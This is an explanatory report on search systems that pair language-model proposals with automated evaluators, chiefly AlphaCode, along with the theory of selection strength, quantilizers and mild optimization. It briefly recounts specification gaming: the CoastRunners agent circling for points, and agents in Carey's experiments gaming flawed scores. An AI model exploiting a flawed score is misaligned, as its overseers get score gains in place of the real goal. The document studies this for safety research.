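# Strong search from ordinary language-model proposals: AlphaCode, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

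## How a language model and an automated evaluator search together

A language model and an automated evaluator can search for computer programs together. The language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes many candidate programs, and the evaluator runs and scores each one. The search then keeps the best candidates or gives them back to the language model as material for another attempt. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built three well-known systems of this kind. AlphaCode (2022) solved competition programming problems that were new to it, while FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) found mathematical constructions that no one had recorded before. Most of the programs that the language models wrote were wrong or no better than earlier ones, so the systems got good results by generating many programs and checking them all.

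Some researchers hope to make powerful AI safer by having it optimize less hard, for instance by keeping each of its choices close to what a trusted source would do. These systems are a natural test of that hope because their searches get remarkable results from ordinary steps.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, write the training objective as a sum over all positions t in a text:

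log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum large, so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text and code get high probability. To produce new text, software picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, continues until the software picks an end marker. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

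One prompt can yield different outputs because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a program the model gives probability 0.8 to a "for" loop and 0.2 to a "while" loop. One run in five then takes the "while" loop, and every later token depends on that choice. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. Raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the outputs barely vary.

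In this report, the *proposer* is the language model that writes the candidates. The *proposal distribution* is its probability distribution over possible outputs, given its prompt. A *mild proposal* is an output that is not unusual under the proposal distribution for its prompt.

An output is unusual only if its probability is low compared with that of the model's typical outputs for the same prompt. Any long output is improbable as an exact string, just as any particular deal of a pack of cards is. For example, if a program has 200 tokens and each had probability 0.9 when it was sampled, the chance of getting exactly that program again is 0.9 to the power 200, or about 7 in 10 billion, even though the program is ordinary. Changing the prompt changes the standard of comparison, so an output that is unusual for one prompt can be typical for another.

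### The evaluator

An *evaluator* is a program that runs a candidate and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict. The tests that programmers use every day are evaluators. For a function that tells whether a given year is a leap year, the tests might feed it 2023, 2024 and 2028 and check that it answers no, yes and yes. A candidate that crashes or gives a wrong answer fails. No person has to read the code, so the evaluator can check thousands of candidates quickly.

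Chen and Jiang think this separates AlphaEvolve from a conversational assistant, because AlphaEvolve judges programs by the results of running them rather than by anyone's opinion, and so can continue for a long time without the model's mistakes accumulating. This applies only to mistakes the evaluator can detect, and its author may not have written a test for every requirement. For example, a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass the three leap-year tests above, but it would be wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year.

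For many mathematical problems, the evaluator's score is closer to the actual goal. For example, if the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy an exact condition, a program can check the condition and count the points, and that count is what the mathematician wants to maximize.

### One round or many

Proposing, scoring and selecting together make up a *round*. The simplest design, called *best-of-n*, has only one round. The proposer answers the same prompt n times, the evaluator scores every answer, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. AlphaCode uses a more elaborate version of this design at a very large scale and discards programs that fail tests.

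Since the prompt stays the same throughout a round, the round can find only answers that the proposer already writes occasionally. Ten thousand draws will almost certainly include a correct answer if one answer in a thousand is correct, since the chance of missing is then about 1 in 20,000. But if only one in ten billion is correct, they will almost certainly include none, however good the evaluator is.

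FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a loop instead. In each of many rounds, the system copies one or more of the high-scoring programs found so far into the prompt and asks the proposer for a better one. The language model itself can stay unchanged, because changing the prompt changes the proposal distribution. Programs that the proposer would almost never have written at the start can become common once the prompt contains something similar. A program's *lineage* is the chain of parent programs that leads to it from the starting program.

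Keeping each improvement as it appears can greatly reduce the number of answers a search needs. Suppose, for illustration, that an excellent program differs from the starting program by five improvements, and that the proposer has a 1 in 100 chance of writing the next one in any answer. If the chances are independent, all five appear together in 1 answer out of 10 billion. A loop that keeps each improvement needs about 100 answers per improvement, or about 500 in total. Chen and Jiang make the same point when they compare the process to how mathematicians work, by making small changes to something that already functions.

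The saving depends on the evaluator raising the score with each of the five improvements. If the score rises only once all five are in place, the loop cannot select for partial progress and does no better than repeated guessing.

### Language models as mutation operators

Loops that vary programs and keep the good ones are much older than language models. In genetic programming, a branch of computer science that borrows from biological evolution, software makes random changes ("mutations") to a population of programs and uses the higher-scoring ones to produce the next generation. But a random change to working code usually breaks it.

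*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random changes to programs with edits written by a language model. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and was trained on edits that programmers had made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Given a program and a short description such as "Small change to make_walker function", it wrote an edit like one a person might make.

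They compared this operator with ordinary genetic mutation on a small task. The correct program adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers planted up to five bugs in it and counted how often a single mutation produced a version that passed the tests. With all five bugs present, ordinary mutation failed in all 100,000 trials, while the language model sometimes fixed every bug in a single mutation. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables in the same calculation, which a programmer would naturally correct together. So an edit that is unremarkable for one source of proposals can be practically out of reach for another, and whether a step counts as small depends on the distribution the proposals come from.

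The main experiment ran the operator in a loop. Each run began with one simple hand-written program that described a two-dimensional walking robot. The evaluator simulated each new robot and measured how far it travelled. The system then sorted the robots by height, width and mass into a grid of 1,728 cells and kept the best robot in each cell. A run took 2,000 iterations of 512 edits, or 1,024,000 evaluations. Runs from most of the starting programs filled nearly the whole grid, although the model had seen no programs of this kind in training. Lehman and colleagues argue that neither the language model nor conventional evolution could have come close to this result alone. They also retrained the model on edits that the search had accepted, which improved the results considerably. Unlike a change of prompt, retraining alters the model that proposes the edits.

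Later systems mostly dropped the specialized edit model and prompted a general one instead. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) formalizes such an algorithm, in which prompts to a language model replace the traditional evolutionary operators.

### Goodhart's law and mild optimization

Each of these searches optimizes a score hard, which can make the score a worse guide to the goal it stands for. This hazard is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure may track a goal well under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a person or an algorithm optimizes the measure hard.

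*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a famous case in which researchers trained an AI agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as a stand-in for racing well. The agent circled endlessly in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

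El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and find that the effect of optimizing the measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur. When very large errors are too common, the highest-scoring candidates are increasingly those with the largest errors. Further optimization may then be useless for the true goal, which they call a weak Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call a strong one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, adds that some forms of the problem tend to appear only at high levels of optimization. A score's reliability under a weak search is therefore poor evidence that it will be reliable under a strong one.

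One response to flawed measures is to write better ones, and another is to optimize the flawed ones less. Some theory supports the second approach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo by pursuing an imperfect measure, even where a sufficiently capable agent pursuing such a measure would cause catastrophe.

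Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, turned this reply into a research problem called *mild optimization*. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), they ask how to design a system that reaches its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, and then does not keep spending resources to raise its score slightly further. They point out that many existing systems are mild only because they are weak, and that this mildness disappears as systems improve.

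Accepting any plan that is good enough does not solve the problem. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent certainty, they write, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which meets the requirement. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* adds that a system that accepts any good-enough plan may also build a second system that maximizes, since that gets the job done. Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best action it can find.

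*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shares the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than finding the intended behaviour. But it predicts that a uniform limit on optimization would hurt performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

### The question

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggested that one option is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For programming, a language model that has learned from human-written code is a fair approximation of this distribution, since its ordinary outputs are roughly what a programmer might type. One could therefore hope to keep an AI system mild by letting it choose only among these outputs, and the searches above come close to doing this. This leaves open whether the whole search is mild when every proposal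 is.

There is an argument that it is not. In its plainest form it runs as follows.

Premise 1: In these searches every proposal is mild, meaning that it is an ordinary output of the proposer for the prompt it answered.

The second premise is that the search as a whole is strong. It ends with programs that the language model would almost never write in response to the starting prompt, and some of them score higher than anything previously known.

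If keeping every proposal mild were enough to keep a search mild, a search made only of mild proposals would be mild.

Conclusion: Keeping every proposal mild is not enough to keep a search mild.

"Mild" describes a single output in premise 1 and an entire process in premise 2, and the baseline differs between the two. A single proposal is compared with what the proposer typically writes for the current prompt, which in a loop already contains the winners of earlier rounds. The whole search is compared with what the proposer would have written at the start. The distance between them can be measured as *selection strength*, which is how far selection has moved the outputs away from the proposal distribution.

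## How much selection one round applies, and how much many rounds apply

The usual measure of selection strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a number for how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let P(y) be the probability that the proposer writes output y for a given prompt, and let Q(y) be the probability that the system ends up with y after scoring and selecting. The ratio Q(y)/P(y) is the factor by which selection has made y more likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over the outputs that the system ends up with:

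KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) ), summed over all outputs y

QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* describes the log ratio as the information a single draw provides for distinguishing the two distributions. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If selection discards nine tenths of the distribution and leaves the rest in its old proportions, every surviving output becomes ten times as likely, and the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Keeping only a thousandth of the distribution in the same way gives about 6.9 nats.

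### One round of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from a short calculation. Give each possible output a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the proposal distribution that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The winner of n draws lies below some level t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this density is also the factor by which selection has made an output at percentile u more likely. Averaging its logarithm gives

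KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

For n = 10 this is 1.4 nats, and for n = 1,000,000 it is 12.8 nats. The second term is never more than 1, so the result grows with the logarithm of n. Once n is large, making the round ten times larger adds only about 2.3 nats.

For some years researchers treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Hilton and Gao (2022) among the papers that did so, and proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n with a large n almost always returns the better output, but the model already produced that output half the time, so selection can at most double its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about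 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The formula is accurate when no single output is likely to appear twice among the n draws. If no output has a probability above δ and no two outputs tie, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. If no program is more likely than the 200-token example above, which has a probability of 7 in 10 billion, the error for best-of-10 is at most about a ten-millionth of a nat.

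Ties matter more in practice, because many evaluators only return pass or fail. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction w of the proposer's outputs pass, and the system keeps drawing until one does, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the expected number of draws is 1/w. If one program in a thousand passes, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Testing more programs after that doesn't increase it, because the evaluator cannot rank one passing program above another.

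A large divergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. The same paper proves that the winner of n draws beats a fresh draw with probability at most n/(n+1), which is 91 percent for n = 10, but the margin may be very small. If everything the proposer writes for a prompt is about equally poor, the output chosen with 12.8 nats of selection will be poor too.

### Many rounds

In a loop, the winner of each round goes into the next prompt. The natural comparison is the same loop with the selection taken out, where the proposer writes one program per round and the system passes it on whatever its score. The search leaves behind a path of programs y₁, y₂, …, y_T, one for each round. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the divergences of the rounds add up, a result called the chain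 rule:

KL(path) = Σ (average KL of round t, given the rounds before it), summed over t = 1, …, T

With best-of-10 in every round, each term is at most 1.4 nats, so a hundred rounds can reach about 140 nats with only 1,000 samples. A single round would need about 10⁶¹ samples to match that, because ln n would have to be about 141.

| Design | Samples | Largest possible KL along the path (nats) |
|---|---|---|
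| 1 round of best-of-10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 round of best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 1 round of best-of-1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 |
| 10 rounds of best-of-100 | 1,000 | 36 |
| 100 rounds of best-of-10 | 1,000 | 140 |

Beirami and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for blockwise best-of-n, which selects while the model is still writing. The model writes n versions of the next few tokens, a scoring function picks one, and the model continues from there. The bound on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The method in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete answers, although it writes out only n continuations at each point.

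The 140 nats measure the divergence of the whole path, and the divergence of the last program alone may be much smaller. Suppose that the proposer ignored the earlier winners in every round. The path's divergence would still be 140 nats, because all hundred programs in it would be best-of-10 winners, but the last program would be only 1.4 nats from the proposal distribution. Even when later rounds do build on earlier ones, many paths can lead to the same program, and the endpoint alone does not identify which path the search took. The endpoint's divergence can be anything up to that of the path.

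Both figures compare the search with a hundred rounds of edits without selection, which would also have changed the program, probably for the worse. They don't measure how far the result is from what the proposer would write if given the starting prompt once. That distance is closer to what people mean when they say that a result was out of the model's reach, but it is hard to calculate for a real system.

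### A hundred coins

Coins make the difference easy to see, since every quantity is computable. The proposer tosses 100 fair coins, and the evaluator counts heads.

An average draw of 100 coins has 50 heads. The best of a million independent draws has about 74, and fewer than one in a thousand sets of a million draws includes a draw with 80 or more. All 100 coins come up heads about once in 10³⁰ draws, which is too rare for independent sampling to produce.

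Now suppose the search starts with a random toss of n coins and changes the row over many rounds. In each round, the proposer turns over one randomly chosen coin, and the system keeps the new row if it has at least as many heads as the old one. *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (2013) proves that the expected number of proposals until all n coins show heads is n·ln(n/2) + 0.577n + 0.5, with an error that approaches zero as n grows. For n = 100, this is about 450.

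When k tails remain, a randomly chosen coin shows tails with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k proposals on average. Starting from 50 tails, the expected total is 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1, or about 450. Improvements take longer as fewer tails remain. The search needs only about 65 proposals to go from 50 heads to 74, the level that the best of a million independent draws reached. A bound in *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis* (2020) puts the expected time to reach 93 heads at about 190 proposals, which leaves about 260 for the last seven coins.

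Each proposal in this search is ordinary, because all hundred possible moves are equally likely and the proposer does not favor heads. Near the end, 99 moves in 100 would make the row worse. Yet the original toss would produce the final row only once in 10³⁰ attempts, which puts the endpoint 69 nats from the starting distribution. All of that distance comes from the rule about which rows to keep.

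A good start, such as tossing all the coins many times and climbing from the best toss, helps a little. According to *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018), the number of proposals saved by a suitable start of this kind grows only like the square root of n·ln n, while the total grows like n·ln n.

How strictly the system keeps its gains matters far more. The Metropolis algorithm is a related search that sometimes accepts a worse row. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023) finds that on this same problem its running time stays polynomial in n only if it rejects losses strictly enough, and that it must be stricter as n grows. This makes sense because harmful moves vastly outnumber helpful ones when the row is nearly all heads, so a search that accepts even a modest share of the harmful ones loses heads as fast as it gains them.

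### The quantilizer's guarantee

The quantilizer is an attempt to select while keeping a limit on the damage. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Rank all actions by score, and let P now be the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with parameter q, between 0 and 1, chooses action a with probability

- P(a)/q, if a lies in the top fraction q of the distribution,
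- whatever probability is left over, if a sits exactly on the cut-off,
- 0, if a lies below it.

With q = 1, this is imitation of the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes maximization over all the actions that have nonzero probability under that distribution.

The guarantee rests on one fact, that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Above the cut-off the factor is exactly 1/q, and below it the factor is zero. For the action on the cut-off, the actions at or above it have a combined trusted probability of at least q, so the leftover cannot exceed P(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody wrote into the score. Then

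expected cost under the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under P

If the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000, even if disasters score highly. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The harm done by the winner cannot exceed the combined harm of all n draws, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But for best-of-1,000,000 the bound is a factor of a million, which is too weak to limit the probability of a disaster that a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of causing.

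These limits apply to the largest ratio between the two distributions. KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one ratio is large. For example, a system might copy the trusted distribution but raise the chance of a particular disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred. The disaster is now 10,000 times as likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.08 nats, far less than that of best-of-10. A cap on KL divergence alone would therefore protect only weakly against rare disasters.

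The guarantee holds only if the trusted distribution is safe on average and, as Carey shows, there is a limit on how good the unscored consequences can be. Without that limit, the trusted distribution might look acceptable only because a few very beneficial actions offset some very harmful ones. Selection could then remove the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that if the unscored consequences can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

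He also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop forward. The agents that maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than they did on the real aim. The strictest quantilizer, at q = 0.01, was clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. This does not contradict the proof, because the trained systems only approximated the ideal quantilizer, but it suggests that the guarantee is a poor guide to how much a quantilizer will achieve.

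### The guarantee over many steps

In those tasks Carey treated a whole strategy for playing an episode as one action, so the system selected only once, among complete demonstrations. A loop selects again at every step. Suppose a quantilizer acts T times and each trusted distribution depends on its earlier actions. Each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a complete sequence can become up to q⁻ᵀ times as likely. The guarantee on expected cost weakens by the same factor, which is 10¹⁰ when q = 0.1 and T = 10.

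In the worst case, a harm occurs only if all ten steps fall in the top tenth by score. Sampling steps from the trusted distribution would cause it once in 10 billion attempts. The quantilizer takes every step from the top tenth, so it causes the harm every time, even though no single step is more than ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

The guarantee is much stronger if the steps are independent. If each day's harm depends only on that day's action, and nothing done today changes what is possible or normal tomorrow, then the factor 1/q holds for each day and so for the total. The guarantee fails when harm builds up across steps. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

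A designer could make each step milder, but with many steps this leaves little selection at each one. To keep the overall factor at 10 across ten dependent steps, each step would have to choose from the top 79 percent of the trusted distribution. Across a hundred steps, each would have to choose from the top 98 percent, which excludes only the bottom 2 percent. The designer could instead quantilize once over complete sequences, as Carey did. That restores the factor 1/q, but the system must then find good sequences by drawing them whole, and it loses the advantage that made the loop so much faster in the coin example.

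### When selection accumulates

Running many rounds is not enough to produce any of this. Selection accumulates across rounds only under two conditions.

First, the selected outputs must change later proposals. A system that runs the same prompt a thousand times and keeps the best answer has done one large round, even if it draws the answers in batches. Copying the best outputs into the prompt is one way to meet the condition. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyses another, in which software draws a sample of solutions, scores them, and refocuses the distribution it draws from on a top percentage. If each new distribution were exactly the top tenth of the previous one, ten rounds would leave the best ten-billionth of the original. The final distribution would differ from the original by the full 23 nats, because each round would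 keep all the selection from earlier rounds.

In a loop over programs, a round contributes to a result only if its winner is an ancestor of that result. The number of selection steps behind a result is therefore the length of its lineage, which can be far smaller than the number of rounds in the run. Selection adds up in the same way whether or not the score is right, so a loop can accumulate score gains that come from the evaluator's errors as readily as real improvements.

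The second condition, as with the five improvements earlier, is that small steps must lead to the result and none of them may lower the score. The coins meet this condition because turning over any tail adds a point, whatever the other coins show. If only a row of 100 heads scored, the search would be random and need roughly 10³⁰ proposals.

A score can also lead the search to a dead end. For example, the coins could be scored in 50 pairs, with two points for two heads, one point for two tails and nothing for a mixed pair. All heads is still the best row. But once a pair shows two tails, turning either coin lowers the score by a point, so the system rejects the move. On average half the pairs get stuck on two tails, and the search stops with about 50 heads, about as many as a random toss gives.

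A proposer that sometimes turned over both coins of a pair would escape, because it could go from two tails to two heads in one step. Similarly, Lehman and colleagues' language model could fix all five planted bugs in one edit.

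## AlphaCode: a million samples and one round of filtering

AlphaCode samples and filters programs in a single round. It can write a million programs for one problem, but it never includes one in the prompt for another, so it can't build on the programs it selects. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* and measure how its results change with the number of samples. *Science* published the paper in December 2022, ten months after DeepMind announced the system in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022).

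AlphaCode's task was competitive programming. Contestants typically get five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem statement explains in prose what a program must do, often through a story, and gives one or more small examples of input and correct output. Contestants submit whole programs, which a server runs on hidden tests with limits on time and memory, and wrong submissions incur penalties.

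In one problem, called Backspace, a program must decide whether a person typing one string of letters could end up with a second string by pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. Typing "ababa" this way can produce "ba" but not "bb". The strings can have 100,000 letters, so the program can't try every combination of keys. AlphaCode's solution compares the strings from the end and skips two letters at each mismatch, because a backspace removes the letter it replaces and the one before it.

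### From a problem statement to ten submissions

DeepMind first trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub. The largest version had 41 billion parameters. With only this training, a version with 1 billion parameters wrote 13,000 programs for each of the new contest problems in a validation set and solved none of them.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the team trained the model further on CodeContests, a dataset it had collected of 13,328 past contest problems with both correct and incorrect human solutions. A label in each training prompt marked the solution as correct or incorrect. At contest time the label was always "correct", so the model could learn from wrong programs without imitating them. The training also gave extra weight to tokens to which the model already assigned high probability. Solving a problem takes only one correct program, so the model did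 not need to cover every way people had solved it.

For each new problem, the model writes up to about a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make the programs differ, the team added a random difficulty rating and random topic tags to the problem statement in each prompt. The tags affect what the model writes. On a problem about prime numbers, it wrote 29 correct programs in about 2,000 samples with the tag "number theory", and 9 with "brute force". The real tags are secret during a contest, but random ones spread the samples over different approaches. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5 percent of the validation problems when every sample had its own random tags, and 11.9 percent when all samples for a problem shared one random set.

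AlphaCode's samples were only slightly more varied than the distribution the model had learned, because it was trained at a temperature of 0.2 and sampled at 0.25. For a model trained at the usual temperature of 1, sampling at 0.25 would make the outputs very uniform.

The system then runs every program on the example tests from the problem statement and discards those that fail. This removes more than 99 percent of them. For the largest model, an average of 0.73 percent passed, or about 7,300 in a million. The share varied greatly, and on about 8 percent of the validation problems, none of a million samples passed.

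Thousands of programs can remain, but DeepMind allowed AlphaCode only ten submissions per problem, roughly what a human contestant might make. Many of these programs are different ways of writing the same procedure, so choosing ten at random would waste submissions. To avoid this, a second model reads the problem statement and writes new test inputs. The system runs up to 8,192 of the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs and groups those that give identical outputs, which it can do without knowing the correct outputs. It then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

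By the previous section's measure, a filter that passes 0.73 percent of samples applies about 4.9 nats of selection. Clustering adds more, but each submission is still one of at most a million independent draws, so the best-of-1,000,000 limit of 12.8 nats applies however the system chooses among them.

### Results against human contestants

The team tested AlphaCode on ten contests that the website Codeforces held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They submitted the programs after the contests had ended and simulated the time penalties. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3 percent, slightly below the middle of the field. The team estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238, which put it in the top 28 percent of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. It may have ranked higher among users than within contests because stronger programmers compete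 more often and so make up more of each contest's field.

With a limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode averaged 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit, its average rank rose only to the top 48.8 percent, and it averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem. In one run, it made 359 wrong submissions before solving an easy problem with a difficulty rating of 900.

The ranking also depended on the simulation's assumption that 7,500 specialized chips drew samples throughout each contest. With the largest possible time penalties, AlphaCode's average rank would have fallen to the top 77.2 percent.

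### What more samples buy

Li and colleagues measured how many validation problems AlphaCode solved with different numbers of samples, always with at most ten submissions.

| Version of AlphaCode | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, basic fine-tuning, no clustering | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| 41 billion parameters, no clustering | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
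| 41 billion parameters, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The solve rate grows roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, so each tenfold increase adds a similar number of percentage points. The gains shrink somewhat at the high end. Without clustering, the largest model gained 7.0 points from the first tenfold increase, 4.3 from the second and 3.6 from the third.

The pattern depends on how rare correct programs are for each problem. Going from 10,000 samples to 100,000 mostly adds solved problems for which between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 sampled programs is correct. If the problems are spread fairly evenly across these powers of ten, growth should be log-linear. The limit on submissions complicates this, since the system must also pick out a correct program from its samples.

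One round of filtering can find programs that the model writes very rarely, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the share of problems solved. If each further tenfold increase in samples raised that share by four percentage points, solving half the validation problems would take about ten billion samples per problem.

Using a better model to propose programs helps much more than drawing more samples. With clustering, the 41-billion-parameter model solved more problems from a thousand samples (21.0 percent) than the basic 1-billion-parameter model did from a million (19.6 percent). Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples.

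The method doesn't work without an evaluator to filter the samples. When the team submitted ten random samples without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat no matter how many programs the model had written.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

The example tests are a weak evaluator because validation problems have only 1.5 of them on average. The largest model wrote programs that passed the example tests on 92 percent of the validation problems, but it solved only 34 percent. On most of the unsolved problems, it submitted programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones.

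The hidden tests can also be too weak. Codeforces doesn't display its longer test cases in full, so a dataset collected from the site lacks many of the hardest ones. Wrong programs that pass every available test are false positives, and they inflate the measured solve rate.

To measure the false positive rate, the team read one passing program for each of 50 problems that the 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved. With the original tests, 62 percent of these programs were wrong. The rate was 60 percent for APPS and 30 percent for HumanEval, two earlier datasets.

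The team then wrote software that made new tests by changing existing inputs, for example by raising a number slightly or swapping letters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 204. The team also dropped validation and test problems with too few tests, or with tests that all had the same answer, because a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. The false positive rate fell to 4 percent, but this was two programs out of 50, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

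Slow programs remained a bigger problem. Another 42 percent of the programs were correct in principle but too slow for the contest's limits, and the improved tests still accepted them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness when they ran published AlphaCode solutions on maximum-size inputs. Eight of 22 C++ programs took more than five seconds.

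The solve rates in the table above are therefore too high by contest standards, especially for hard problems. The largest model apparently solved 32 percent of the eight hardest validation problems, but it solved none of the twelve hardest in a separate test set. Li and colleagues attribute the 32 percent to slow programs and the small number of problems. The Codeforces rankings don't have this problem because the site ran AlphaCode's programs on its own full tests.

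More sampling makes a weak evaluator less reliable, because each additional program is another chance for a wrong one to pass. The team drew a million samples per problem for its own dataset, compared with 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval, and noted that smaller samples tend to produce fewer false positives. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law that can occur without a clever exploit.

### Whether AlphaCode copied its solutions

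AlphaCode could have done well by memorizing old solutions, so its designers split the data by date. All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, and every validation and test problem appeared later.

The AlphaCode team first checked whether copying whole solutions from the training data could solve validation problems. They took one solution from each of the roughly 13,000 training problems and tried them all on every validation problem, but none worked. When they split the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1 percent of the validation problems, so a random split would have rewarded copying.

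To check whether AlphaCode reused the important parts of old programs, the team took 100 of its correct solutions and found the longest stretch of text that each shared with the training data. These matches were slightly longer on average than those in human solutions, but very long matches were rarer. About 3 percent of human solutions shared more than 600 characters with the contest data, compared with less than 1 percent of AlphaCode's. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. The team also broke down 50 solutions by hand and found no copied core logic.

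Changing the problem statement gave further evidence that AlphaCode's programs depended on what the statement asked for and were not just a stock answer for that general kind of problem. When the statement asked for the largest product of two neighboring numbers in a list, 17.1 percent of samples computed it correctly. When it asked for the smallest product instead, only 0.1 percent of samples still solved the original problem.

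Lertbanjongngam and colleagues compared 44 AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human solutions to the same 22 problems. They split each program into overlapping sequences of three tokens and measured how many sequences two programs shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AlphaCode program's closest human match scored 0.56 on average for C++ and 0.50 for Python. Four AlphaCode programs were identical to a human one, all on problems with the lowest difficulty rating. On average, 3.3 percent of the sequences in an AlphaCode C++ program appeared in none of the human solutions.

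These problems are newer than AlphaCode's training data, so it could not have copied those human solutions. The similarity suggests that AlphaCode's successful programs are ordinary contest code, made of pieces that many people use. They are rare among the model's samples for a given problem because most samples are wrong, not because the code is unusual.

### Repeated sampling after AlphaCode

AlphaCode 2, released in December 2023, kept the single round but improved how programs were written and selected. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it used several fine-tuned versions of Gemini Pro, a general language model, to write up to a million programs per problem. The example tests removed about 95 percent of them. The system then kept the ten largest groups of programs with the same behavior and chose from each group the program that another fine-tuned model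 rated most likely to be correct.

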